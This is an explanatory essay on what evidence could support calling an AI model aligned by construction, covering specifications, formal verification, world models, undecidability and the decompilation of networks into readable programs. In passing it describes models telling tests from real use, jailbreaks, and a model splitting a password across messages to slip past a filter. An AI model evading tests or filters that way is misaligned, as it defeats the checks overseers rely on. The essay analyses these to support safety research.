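# Standards of Evidence for Claiming That an AI Model Is Aligned by Construction

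## What does it mean to claim that a model is aligned by construction?

Someone who claims that an AI model is aligned by construction is giving the way it was built, rather than its test results, as the reason to believe that it does what it should. The phrase adapts "correct by construction", which software engineers use for programs that they derive step by step from a statement of what the program must do. Developers instead train today's AI models, which produces models that work but that nobody can read. One proposal for making the claim anyway is to extract what a trained model has learned into parts that people can read, check those parts, and run them in place of the model.

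### Networks, weights and specifications

A neural network is a program in which many simple units, arranged in layers, pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training means running the network on examples and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes, so the patterns it uses come from the data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Most leading general-purpose models are transformers, networks with an "attention" mechanism that gives more influence to the most relevant parts of the input.

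Anyone who holds a network's weights can run it on an input and see the output, but cannot tell from the weights how it will respond to all the inputs that nobody has tried. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) attributes part of this difficulty to wiring, since each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others and most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions at once. Testing only partly solves the problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict risk afterwards, and it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. An argument for alignment that does not depend on test results is therefore attractive.

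Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, borrows the definition that AI is aligned with human values when it reliably does what we think it should do. Kim then separates the technical question of how to encode those values from the normative question about the values themselves. A claim of alignment by construction deals with both through a specification, a statement of what the model must and must not do. The statement may be in ordinary language or formal, which means that a machine can check it. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) gives the usual formal version for networks, in which the network is a function f from input numbers to output numbers. A precondition φ defines the admissible inputs, and a postcondition ψ states what the outputs must satisfy. The network meets the specification if ψ holds of f(x) for every x that satisfies φ. A proof establishes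 this for all such x at once through a sequence of logical steps.

### What "correct by construction" means in software

Engineers have had a strict method for building programs that are correct by construction since the 1970s. *Flexible Correct-by-Construction Programming* (Runge, Bordis and colleagues, 2022) starts from a triple written {P} S {Q}, which means that if the precondition P holds and the statement S runs, then S finishes and the postcondition Q holds. S starts as a hole, which the programmer fills by applying rules, each with a side condition to check. For example, the composition rule lets the programmer split S into two smaller holes, S₁ and S₂, if there is an intermediate condition M for which {P} S₁ {M} and {M} S₂ {Q} both hold. When no holes remain, the program meets its specification, because every rule preserves correctness.

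The worked example is a program that finds the largest number in a list. The precondition is that the list has at least one element. The postcondition is that the result belongs to the list and no element exceeds it. The programmer stores the first element, then writes a loop that must keep the stored number equal to the largest examined so far. It is easy to check that the loop body maintains this condition. If the condition holds when the loop reaches the end of the list, the postcondition follows. The programmer would have caught a mistake at the step that introduced it.

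Runge and colleagues contrast this with post-hoc verification, in which the programmer writes the code first and looks for a proof afterwards. By that standard, the extraction proposal for AI hardly counts as construction, because the network is trained first and the specification comes later. It is closer to post-hoc verification preceded by a rewriting stage, so the derivation does not itself guarantee correctness, and each stage needs its own evidence. *Automatically Generating Test Cases for Safety-Critical Software via Symbolic Execution* (2022) notes that even correct-by-construction approaches may still need testing at unproved points in the chain of refinement and translation.

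### Learn with a network, run something else

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) gave the first full statement of the proposal in *Provably Safe Systems*. They argue that neural networks are valuable for learning algorithms but aren't needed to run them. A network's output changes smoothly as its weights change, so a training procedure can calculate which small adjustment to each weight would help. A search through all possible Python programs can't be guided this way. But once training has found a good algorithm, the network is only one way of running it on parallel hardware, and ordinary software can be about as efficient. So they would replace the network's inference, the running of the trained model on new inputs, with verified code that does the same job. They expect no loss of performance, but their evidence is thin, since the one comparison they cite concerns basic tasks such as low-dimensional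 interpolation, which are very different from anything a language model does.

The plan has four steps: discover the algorithms and knowledge, write the specification, generate code, and prove that the code meets the specification. Machine learning already does the discovery better than people for many tasks. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to keep control of the specification, with AI help. They regard the code and the proof as the hard part, and see two ways to get the code. A language model could write it directly, as a scientist writes down a method that began as intuition. They worry, though, that a model able to turn everything it has learned into code might already be as capable as the systems they hope to control. Alternatively, a separate AI could recover the algorithm from the trained network's weights.

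That second task belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer a network's computations. *Zoom In* (2020) gave the field one of its main ideas by arguing that the connections between neurons contain meaningful algorithms. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that produces one behaviour. OpenAI describes a small circuit in a model trained on Python code. The model must close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. One part of the circuit detects that a quotation mark has occurred, another classifies it as single or double, and an attention operation copies the type to the end of the string. The circuit still does the task when the rest of the model is removed, and the model fails without the circuit's few connections.

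In this proposal, distillation means extracting a readable program, circuit or simpler network from a trained network. Elsewhere in machine learning, the word usually means training a small network to imitate a large one. The result would run as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. The receiving computer checks the proof before running the code, so nobody has to trust whoever or whatever wrote it. This works because a proof can be easy to check even when it is very hard to find. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a general-purpose proof checker of about 300 lines of Python. They also propose hardware that won't run code without a proof.

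In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark keeps the core of the plan. He calls writing code together with its proof "vericoding" and reports success rates between 27% and 82%, depending on the programming language. He also conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can export as code. The whole approach depends on that conjecture, but the talk supports it only with an analogy to humans and gives no measurements.

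Other researchers replace less of the model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) swaps selected attention heads in a model of GPT-2's size for short synthesised programs and leaves much of the network unchanged. *BlockCert* (2025) builds an explicit substitute for each block of a transformer and attaches a certificate recording how closely the substitute matches the original on stated data. A claim about such a hybrid covers only the parts that someone has replaced and checked, unless a separate argument covers the rest.

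### Five links

Spelled out, the claim that a distilled model is aligned by construction is a conjunction:

1. The specification says what we want.
2. The distilled model is what we think it is.
3. The distilled model meets the specification.
4. The artefact that runs is that same model.
5. The setting of use matches the assumptions behind the other four.

Each of these can fail while the rest hold. If the specification is wrong, for example, even a flawless proof that the model meets it is no evidence of alignment. Tegmark and Omohundro observe that it is quite easy to state formally that nobody should gain access to a computer without valid credentials, but they put off the question of how to formalise "don't drive humanity extinct".

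Whether the distilled model is what we think it is depends on two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether people have interpreted the model correctly, so that a part labelled "closes quotation marks" does that and nothing else. The second is whether the model computes what the original network computes. The second question matters a great deal if the developer wants to apply conclusions about the original, such as how well it performs, to the distilled model. It matters less if the specification is complete and the developer can judge the distilled model against it directly.

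The remaining links are easiest to see in a case that raises no hard questions about values. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the weights of 15 small networks from plain-language specifications, without any training, and then tried to prove the networks exact. One network was meant to give the day of the week for any date, but the language model had set one constant to 4 instead of 5, so every answer was a day off. Although the network was small and its builders knew how it worked, it did not meet its specification until they fixed the constant.

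Another network computes distances in a maze, and its proof assumes 32-bit arithmetic. On hardware that switches to a 16-bit format to save time, the same weights give wrong answers from step 684 onwards, so the proof does not apply to the model running there. The arithmetic is part of what engineers call the trusted base, meaning everything that the proof does not cover but that must be right for it to apply to the running system.

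The corrected calendar network assumes that its inputs are real dates between 1600 and 2399. It is exact for those dates, but for anything else it returns some weekday without warning. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list a simple guard for each such assumption, in this case a check that the date is valid. The equivalent guard is much less obvious for a model that accepts any text from anyone.

Because all five links must hold, doubts about them add up. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the links fail independently, the chance that all hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If their failures are dependent, it could be as low as 75%. *AI for software engineering* (2025) makes a similar point about large programs, where 5,000 modules that are each only probably correct have less than a 1% chance of all being correct. This is true even if each module is 99.9% reliable.

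### How strong a claim

The claim that a model meets its specification can mean that it does so on every input in a domain. One of the networks in *Spec2Weights* validates card numbers with a standard checksum, and its certificate covers all 10¹⁶ strings of 16 digits. A program checked them all without testing each one, by tracking which values the network's internal sums could reach. It needed 145 states to account for every string and finished in a tenth of a second.

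The paper closes the remaining gap, between exact arithmetic and the rounding that chips do, by writing all weights, inputs and biases as whole-number multiples of a fixed step. Standard 32-bit arithmetic represents every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly. If the absolute values of the terms each unit adds up satisfy Σ|wx| + |b| ≤ 2²⁴, no partial sum needs rounding, whatever order the chip adds the terms in. A further condition rules out overflow and underflow, so the computed answer equals the exact one.

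A weaker claim attaches a probability. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) summarises work in which Gross and colleagues used an explanation of how a model works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. The theorem is certain, but it guarantees only that the model is right with at least a stated probability on an input drawn at random from a stated distribution. It doesn't identify the inputs on which the model may be wrong. That may be acceptable for a model that predicts quotation marks, but it is worse protection against an adversary, who does not draw inputs at random.

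The weakest evidence is a report that a search found no failure. Tegmark and Omohundro say such evaluations can prove that problems exist but never that they don't. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, says the same of jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. With an opaque model, he says, the only way to discover that a jailbreak exists is to find it. Tests that find no failures can sometimes put a limit on the failure rate. If 3,000 inputs drawn at random from real use produce no failure, the rate is below about one in a thousand with 95% confidence. But testers looking for jailbreaks devise their inputs rather than drawing them at random, so finding none doesn't support any such figure.

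Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property has no proof, it must have a violation that a capable enough adversary could find. This is right in principle for a computer with finitely many states, since checking every state would itself be a proof. But that check may take far too long for anyone to carry out, so failing to find a proof does not show that a violation exists.

A claim that holds for every input in a domain can still cover very little, because the domain may be small. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* verifies its circuit on every prompt in its declared domain, but that domain has only 1,280 prompts. A developer might find a probabilistic claim more useful if it held across everything users actually type.

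### The kinds of evidence

An equivalence check determines whether the distilled model and the original network agree, exactly or within a tolerance, on every input in a domain. A mechanistic proof derives a guarantee about a model's behaviour from an account of how its components work. Formal verification of a compiled part proves that a component meets a formal specification. The component is written or extracted as a program, then installed as code or network weights. A search for misbehaviour looks for an input on which the model breaks its specification. Developers can use any of these in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case can instead rest on an inability argument, which is an argument that the model could not cause the harm in question even if it were badly misaligned.

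## Can alignment be written as a specification that a model can be checked against?

A checkable specification is fairly easy to write for some models. The US Federal Aviation Administration is developing ACAS X, a family of systems that warn of possible mid-air collisions and advise how to avoid them. Researchers have trained small neural networks to give this advice, both for ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, and for a version that only tells pilots to climb or descend. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) analysed the climb-or-descend networks, each of which has six hidden layers of 45 neurons and chooses among nine advisories.

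The precondition describes an encounter in which the other aircraft is flying level, within 8,000 feet above or below the pilot's own. The pilot's aircraft is climbing or descending at no more than 100 feet per second, and a near-collision is 6 to 40 seconds away. The postcondition is that the network chooses an advisory from a set already known to be safe in that situation. Everything in this specification is a number or a comparison between numbers, so a program can check it.

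Choosing which property to verify still takes judgement. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, give the example of a robot that reads road signs. If it mistakes a "yield" sign for a "stop" sign, a strict specification counts this as the same failure as mistaking it for a speed limit sign. They group "stop" and "yield" together as critical signs so that a verifier can distinguish tolerable mistakes from dangerous ones. They acknowledge that the grouping reflects the analyst's view. A verifier can check whether the network respects the grouping, but not whether the grouping is right.

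### Words that resist definition

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe in ordinary language how the companies want their models to behave. Testers can search for replies that violate these documents, but proving that a model complies would require formal definitions of their terms. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses a simple rule of this kind, that a chatbot should never give harmful advice.

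In the rule "never give harmful advice", "never" is easy to define because it means that the rule applies to every input. "Advice" is harder, since a program would have to decide whether a character in a story who explains how to pick a lock is giving advice. "Harmful" is the hardest to define because whether advice does harm depends on facts outside the text. Taking aspirin for a headache is fine for most people, but it can be dangerous for someone on blood thinners. Even with all the facts, people would disagree about some cases. Dalrymple and colleagues expect similar trouble with rules that forbid lying or require following instructions.

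A specification could forbid only advice that the model believes to be harmful. This removes the need to predict what will happen to the user, but it requires a reliable way to read a model's beliefs, which nobody has for an opaque network. A developer could instead use a proxy, such as a list of banned topics. But a proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions may stop doing so once a system optimises against it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

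Another option is to write the specification in logic but let a second trained network decide what counts as harm. This specification is formal enough for a verifier, but the proof shows only that the model avoids whatever the second network labels harmful. Any claim that the model avoids actual harm therefore also depends on that network's accuracy.

### Why a property of outputs is not enough

A specification for the collision-avoidance network could list the right advisory for each input. Checking the network against that list would be worthwhile only if following the list kept the aircraft apart, which depends on how aircraft move. Teuber and colleagues distinguish open-loop verification, which covers only the network as a function from inputs to outputs, from closed-loop verification, which also covers the physical system. In that system, each output changes the situation that produces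 the next input. Most closed-loop tools can follow this loop only for a fixed time, usually seconds.

Teuber and colleagues avoid the time limit by splitting the problem in two. In their simplest example, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. They first define which accelerations are permitted at each distance and relative speed. Full braking is always permitted, and other accelerations are permitted only under stated conditions. They then prove that a car choosing only permitted accelerations never hits the one in front. The proof uses an invariant, a condition on distance and speed that holds at the start, excludes a collision, and still holds after any permitted choice.

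The remaining question, which is open-loop, is whether the network chooses a permitted acceleration whenever the invariant holds. If it does, the guarantee carries over to the network for a trip of any length. The first proof covers the physics, and people can reuse it for other networks. The guarantee also depends on that proof's assumptions, so it would not apply if the car in front braked.

For the aircraft, Teuber and colleagues analysed eight cases, defined by the advisory the pilot had already received. The network was safe when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend", and unsafe in the other six cases. In one counterexample, the pilot had been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the network reversed this to a descent, and a near-collision followed six seconds later. The two safe results hold only if the other aircraft flies level. When Teuber and colleagues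 let it climb or descend, they found counterexamples in those two cases too. Earlier researchers had proved the same design correct in one setting and disproved it in another, because their assumptions about the world differed between the two.

In 2022, Bak and Tran used a closed-loop analysis and reported that a neural network compression of an early ACAS Xu prototype was unsafe. Teuber and colleagues point out that Bak and Tran's method rounds values to a coarser grid, so it in effect analyses a substitute for the real system.

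### World model, specification, verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues generalise this approach under the name "guaranteed safe AI", which has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then uses the world model to prove that the system meets the specification, or at least to bound the probability that it does not. In the aircraft case, the world model is the equations of motion and the specification is the absence of near-collisions.

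A specification can be easier to write when it covers the world around a system as well as the system itself. Nobody can formally define correct pedestrian recognition for a self-driving car's camera software, because that would require a definition of how pedestrians look. It is much easier to specify that the car must not hit a pedestrian, but checking this requires a model of streets, sensors and people.

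The world model will be imperfect, and Dalrymple and colleagues want the safety guarantee to account for its errors. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps if the world model is right. Then the probability that the system is actually safe for those n steps is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand, in which case even a valid proof would provide little assurance.

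One conservative proposal for dealing with people, whom no model predicts well, is to have the world model specify a set of things a person might do and require the verifier to show that the system is safe whichever of them happens. This works well for a car, because there is a limit to how fast pedestrians can move. It looks much less promising for a chatbot. If the world model includes everything a person could do with a reply, hardly any useful reply will pass verification, but someone has to justify leaving anything out.

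### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that for most of the threats that matter, alignment can't be written as a specification that a model can be checked against. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, he says, and at best we'll get guarantees about rough approximations of the physical world. For example, engineers formally verified that the Perseverance rover's Mars landing software would not fail because of internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes only around a fifth of the risk to software.

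His main example is a machine that synthesises DNA. He says that proving it can't make anything harmful would require predicting what a new virus does to a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting measurements. A multi-year project at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Hatfield-Dodds likewise calls the biology involved "wildly past the state of the art" in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

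Dickson thinks misinformation from chatbots is even harder to model. A reply might end up on social media, in a political speech or in an email to a stranger, so it is unclear whose minds to model. A genuine photograph can also mislead out of context. And if a company offered a proof that its chatbot was harmless, a user connecting over the internet could not tell whether the proof was about the model producing the replies.

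One reader replied that Dickson was attacking a stronger proposal than the one actually made. Dalrymple and colleagues do propose some much narrower properties, such as that a DNA synthesiser provably cannot make certain pathogens. Checking an order against a list of known pathogens doesn't require a simulated body. But they also hope to bound the overall risk of harmful uses of synthesised DNA, and Dickson's objection applies to that goal. The narrow property would be valuable, but it would not cover pathogens missing from the list.

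Dickson also goes too far in expecting guarantees about approximations to hold only over short periods. The cruise-control proof has no time limit. It is still about an approximation, but engineers can judge whether that approximation is good enough because they can measure a car's maximum braking.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply more ambitiously that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably, as in the most worrying scenarios, then a sufficiently accurate world model is also possible. I don't think this shows that they can get the kind of world model they need. An AI planning to cause harm only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover everything the AI might do. The AI's own model might also be unreadable, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when modelling people. They argue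 more convincingly that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Even a perfect specification would leave the problem of computing whether a model meets it. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no algorithm can decide in general whether an AI system will harm people. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to alignment. Both papers rely on Rice's theorem, which is about properties of what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

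A simple version of the argument uses the halting problem. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose a checker could determine whether any program ever does something forbidden. For any program M and input i, we could write a new program that simulates M on i without doing anything forbidden, then does something forbidden if the simulation finishes. The new program is safe exactly when M runs forever on i. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

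Rice's theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every program, but it does not rule out proofs about particular programs. The certificate for the card-number network in *Spec2Weights* is one such proof. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes an earlier step in the argument. Using a different formalism for the traits of machines, Fox concludes that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether we can decide if an arbitrary machine has a given trait.

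Melo and colleagues accept the theorem and conclude that developers should stop trying to verify arbitrary models. They would instead build only from a finite set of models that provably have the desired property and operations that provably preserve it, so that everything built this way has the property too. They also want every system to halt. An ordinary feed-forward network always does, because it performs a fixed number of operations. If its input has L bits, alignment is decidable because one could in principle check all 2ᴸ inputs, but a prompt of 1,000 characters at eight bits each already has about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possibilities. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting does not make a system aligned.

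Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that this escape works only for one fixed, finite system at a time, whose safety exhaustive search can settle. No algorithm can decide in general whether a property holds across all finite configurations, or whether a system that rewrites itself will still be safe after the next rewrite. This is a serious obstacle to certifying a self-modifying system permanently. It matters less for a distilled model whose code stays fixed, because the developer needs a proof about that one program and a new proof after each update.

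### Do aligned parts make an aligned whole?

Alignment, unlike some other properties, does not carry over from parts to wholes. If two operations each halt, then running one after the other also halts. But if a filter blocks any message containing a password, a model could send half of the password in one message and half in the next, and both would pass. Melo and colleagues describe a related problem with agents, which run a language model in a loop. A guarantee about each output of the model does not cover the loop, which might never stop. They propose a counter that forces the loop to stop, but to prevent the model from splitting the password, the specification would have to cover the whole conversation.

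Someone could get around a guarantee from outside the model by translating a forbidden request into one that the model accepts, then translating the answer back. The model may meet its specification throughout, even though the model and translator together do what the specification was meant to prevent. Developers have much less control over what users attach to a model than over what goes into it.

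In ordinary software, the composition rule requires each part to have a precise contract that fits those of its neighbours. A general label of "aligned" is not precise enough to meet this condition. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that many AI components have no formal specification, and point to techniques for inferring such contracts automatically. Even where the contracts fit, small errors allowed in each part can add up.

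Even with a proof checker, someone has to decide what each proof should establish. Melo and colleagues assume a "judge", a function that takes an input and an output and returns whether the output is acceptable. Given a judge, they can easily build an aligned system by running any model that halts, passing its output to the judge, and substituting a harmless dummy reply whenever the judge rejects it. This is alignment by construction, and it requires no understanding of the model. But the entire difficulty is then in building the judge, which they do not supply. They also do not supply aligned parts for a language model. The operations they list, such as addition, multiplication and activation functions, provably halt, but it makes no sense to ask whether multiplication is aligned. A contract about behaviour has to apply to a larger piece of the network, one that does a job people can describe.

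## How is a neural network turned into a program that people can read?

Researchers turn a neural network into a readable program by combining two operations. Exact translation rewrites the network in another form without changing its output on any input. For example, someone could write out all of the network's multiplications and additions as Python code, but nobody would learn anything from reading it. Simplification removes or replaces parts to make the result shorter, and usually changes some outputs. The programs described below are readable mostly because of simplification, so a theorem about the translation doesn't cover them.

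### Recurrent networks into Python

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presented an early automatic method called MIPS. Tegmark, a co-author, described the paper's aim as a first step towards the plan he had set out with Omohundro. MIPS works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. If xᵢ is the i-th item and hᵢ is the hidden state after reading it, then hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) and the output is yᵢ = g(hᵢ), where f and g are small networks.

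MIPS first searches for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly. The weights of that network still look random, because many different sets of weights produce the same outputs. For example, one can multiply the hidden state by an invertible matrix and undo the multiplication wherever the network uses the state. MIPS uses changes like this to find weights that are easier to read. In principle these changes leave the outputs exactly the same, except for the last step, which rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

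Next, MIPS converts the network into a finite state machine, which has a limited number of states and a table giving the next state for each combination of state and input. In a network that had learned to add binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters. The four clusters represent two bits, the digit to output and the carry. In other networks, the hidden states lie on a grid, from which MIPS recovers whole numbers. For instance, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, plus 0.2.

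Once MIPS treats all the hidden states in a cluster as one state, f and g become lookup tables. MIPS then looks for the shortest formula that reproduces each table and puts the formulas into a Python template. The program for binary addition keeps a carry b and reads one digit from each number, c and d. It outputs 1 if an odd number of b, c and d are 1, and sets the new carry to 1 if b + c + d > 1. To add 3 (011) and 1 (001), it starts with the lowest digits, 1 and 1, so it outputs 0 and carries 1. The next digits are 1 and 0, so with the carry it again outputs 0 and carries 1. The last digits are both 0, so it outputs the carried 1. The result is 100, which is 4.

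Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks that recurrent networks had learned with 100% accuracy. MIPS solved 32 of them, meaning that it produced a Python program that was also 100% accurate. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 by writing programs from examples, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Language models have improved so much since then that this comparison is mostly of historical interest. MIPS's failure on the other 30 networks, which did their tasks perfectly, is more relevant here.

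Some of those networks were noisy enough to put a few wrong entries in the lookup table, so no simple formula fitted it. Others stored information in continuous quantities, so they did not behave like finite state machines. This is why MIPS failed on the task of finding the most frequent number in a list.

The main approximation in MIPS is the clustering. The Python program ignores small differences between hidden states in the same cluster, but in the network these differences might build up over a long list until they change an output. Accuracy on lists of 10 or 20 items doesn't rule this out. Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool called Dafny to prove that the addition program is correct for any two binary numbers, but this doesn't prove that the network is.

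When MIPS succeeds, the program shows the network's entire computation, but it may still be hard to follow. Without the tidying stage, the program for adding up the last five numbers has five variables with starting values such as 198 and −11, and updates them in ways that look arbitrary. The tidied program stores the last five numbers and adds them.

### Transformers into D-RASP

Language models are transformers, not recurrent networks. Researchers had already designed RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to a transformer's, and Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did the reverse. They trained small transformers in the ordinary way, each on a single task such as sorting numbers or copying a string, and extracted programs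 from them in a dialect of RASP called D-RASP ("decompiled RASP").

A D-RASP program starts with two variables. One, *token*, records which symbol is at each position, and the other, *pos*, records the number of the position. The program then uses four main operations:

- *Select* gives a score to each pair of positions, which determines how much the later one draws on the earlier one.
- *Aggregate* turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, then takes a weighted average of a variable over all positions so far.
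- An *elementwise operation* applies some function at each position separately.
- *Project* turns a variable into a score for each possible output symbol.

Select and aggregate together describe attention. The elementwise operation describes the feed-forward network that follows attention in each layer of a transformer.

Huang and colleagues prove that any transformer built like GPT-2 has a D-RASP program with exactly the same outputs, provided it meets one condition. Their proof also gives a recipe for writing the program from the weights, which mostly consists of multiplying out brackets. Each position in a transformer has a vector, a list of numbers, to which every layer adds its results. Before the first layer, this vector is E·token + P·pos, where E and P are learned matrices. To score a pair of positions, an attention head computes

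(E·token + P·pos)ᵀ QᵀK (E·token + P·pos),

where the left-hand bracket belongs to the later position and the right-hand one to the earlier, and Q and K are also learned matrices. Multiplying out gives four terms, which compare token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes one select line in the program.

The matrices in these lines have the advantage of labels that people understand. The network's own vector might hold 256 numbers with no obvious individual meaning, whereas an entry in the program's token-with-token matrix shows how strongly one particular symbol attends to another. Later layers work the same way, with a separate variable for each route information could have taken to that point.

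The condition concerns layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each attention or feed-forward step by subtracting the average of its entries and dividing by roughly their standard deviation. Because the divisor depends on the whole vector, the brackets no longer multiply out. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the division:

(x − x̄)γ / √(σ²(x) + ε) + β becomes (x − x̄)γ′ + β.

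Here x̄ is the average, σ²(x) is the variance, ε is a small constant, γ and β are learned, and γ′ is the replacement constant.

The theorem requires both sides to be exactly equal, which is generally not true for a trained network. Huang and colleagues therefore look for the constants that change the outputs least, then measure how often the altered model still agrees with the original. They cite evidence that fine-tuning can make language models satisfy the assumption with little loss of performance, but a fine-tuned model is a different network. In practice, the approximation starts before any pruning.

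### From 16 million lines to three

The program that the theorem provides is usually far too long to read. Huang and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and four attention heads per layer to find the most frequent character in a string. Its D-RASP translation had 16,201,616 lines, while the translation of a one-layer model for the same task had 56.

The program is long because there are many routes through the network. It starts with two variables. Each of the four heads in the first layer produces a new version of both, which adds eight and makes ten. Counting a separate feed-forward operation for each of these doubles the total to 20. Every layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, so there are 2,000 by the time the fourth layer begins. Each of that layer's four heads has a select line for every pair of variables, so the fourth layer alone has 4 × 2,000², or 16 million,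 select lines.

Huang and colleagues avoid writing all this out by pruning in stages. They remove unnecessary connections between whole components first, then split what remains into separate routes and prune those, and finally prune individual select lines. At each stage, they attach an adjustable gate to every connection. In the first two stages, closing a gate replaces the signal with a constant, so the connection no longer carries any information about the input. They train the gates to minimise

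D(original, pruned) + λ × (number of connections kept),

where D measures how far the pruned model's output probabilities are from the original's. A larger λ gives a shorter program that is usually less faithful. They try many values and keep the shortest program that passes their test for success. This is causal pruning, because it depends on what happens to the output when a connection stops working.

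The next step replaces the remaining learned operations with primitives, simple operations from a library that Huang and colleagues wrote by hand. One primitive makes each position attend to earlier positions with the same symbol, and another makes each position attend to the one just before it. The researchers accept a replacement if the program still agrees with the original model often enough. In the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of select operations, 30% of project operations and 19% of elementwise operations.

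Where no primitive fits a select or project operation, Huang and colleagues simplify its matrix by pushing entries towards zero and whole numbers, and a person can then inspect it. Elementwise operations are harder to interpret. If no primitive fits, a small neural network remains inside the program, and people have to work out what it does from its outputs for some sample inputs. The program for sorting numbers contains one of these networks. On the twelve sample inputs that Huang and colleagues display, it seems to pick out the largest entry in a list, or to signal the end when no entry stands out. This is a sensible reading, but twelve examples can't show that the network does nothing else.

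### The most-frequent-character program

Both the 56-line and the 16-million-line translations shrank to the same three lines. In words, they are:

1. Average *token* over all positions, giving each the same weight.
2. Use the resulting share of each character as its output score.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities.

The blog post *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Bakalova, 2026), which has the same title as the paper, explains the program line by line. The string "abacab" has eight positions when a marker is added at each end, so the first line gives "a" a share of 3/8, "b" 2/8 and "c" 1/8. The second line multiplies these shares by a diagonal matrix, so that each character's share counts only towards that character. The third line therefore gives "a" the highest probability. The program has no select lines because it doesn't need to treat positions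 differently, and it works for strings of any length.

MIPS had failed on a very similar task because the recurrent networks represented frequencies as continuous quantities. D-RASP variables can take any real value, so they can represent these frequencies. Huang and colleagues also trained ten one-layer models from different random starting points. The pruned circuits took seven different forms, but all ten yielded the same program.

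The program does not compute exactly what the network computes. If a computer runs the three lines without rounding errors, they give the right answer for any string that has a single most frequent character, so the program and the network disagree whenever the network gets such a string wrong. The one-layer network was right on 98.4% of strings of 101 to 150 characters. Simplification has removed some of the network's mistakes, which is useful to a developer who plans to run the program but misleading to anyone using the program to learn how the network might fail.

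### Which models could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 symbols, then tested them on inputs of up to 150. They expected decompilation to work for models that generalised to the longer inputs, because earlier research had linked this ability to the existence of a short RASP program for the task. They found models that generalised on eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, and they could decompile these models. They could not decompile the models that failed to generalise, including those for the other three tasks, one of which was binary addition.

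Huang and colleagues also tried 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by precise rules. One contains every string of correctly matched brackets nested at most four deep. At each position, the model had to output which symbols could come next. Models for 14 of the languages generalised, and they decompiled nine of these but none of the three that did not generalise.

The method failed on five of the models that generalised, even though all five were 100% accurate at every length tested. It failed because a constant could not replace their layer normalisation. One of the five was the model for brackets nested up to three deep, even though the method worked for depths of two, four and twelve. This method may therefore not find a readable program even when a model performs perfectly on a simple, well-defined task.

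The link between whether a model can be decompiled and whether it generalises is also not strict. Huang and colleagues trained ten models per task from different random starting points. They decompiled at least three that had not generalised and failed to decompile at least three that had. They also examined six models that were nearly perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones. Three of these became decompilable when the program had to match the model only on short inputs, but the other three did not.

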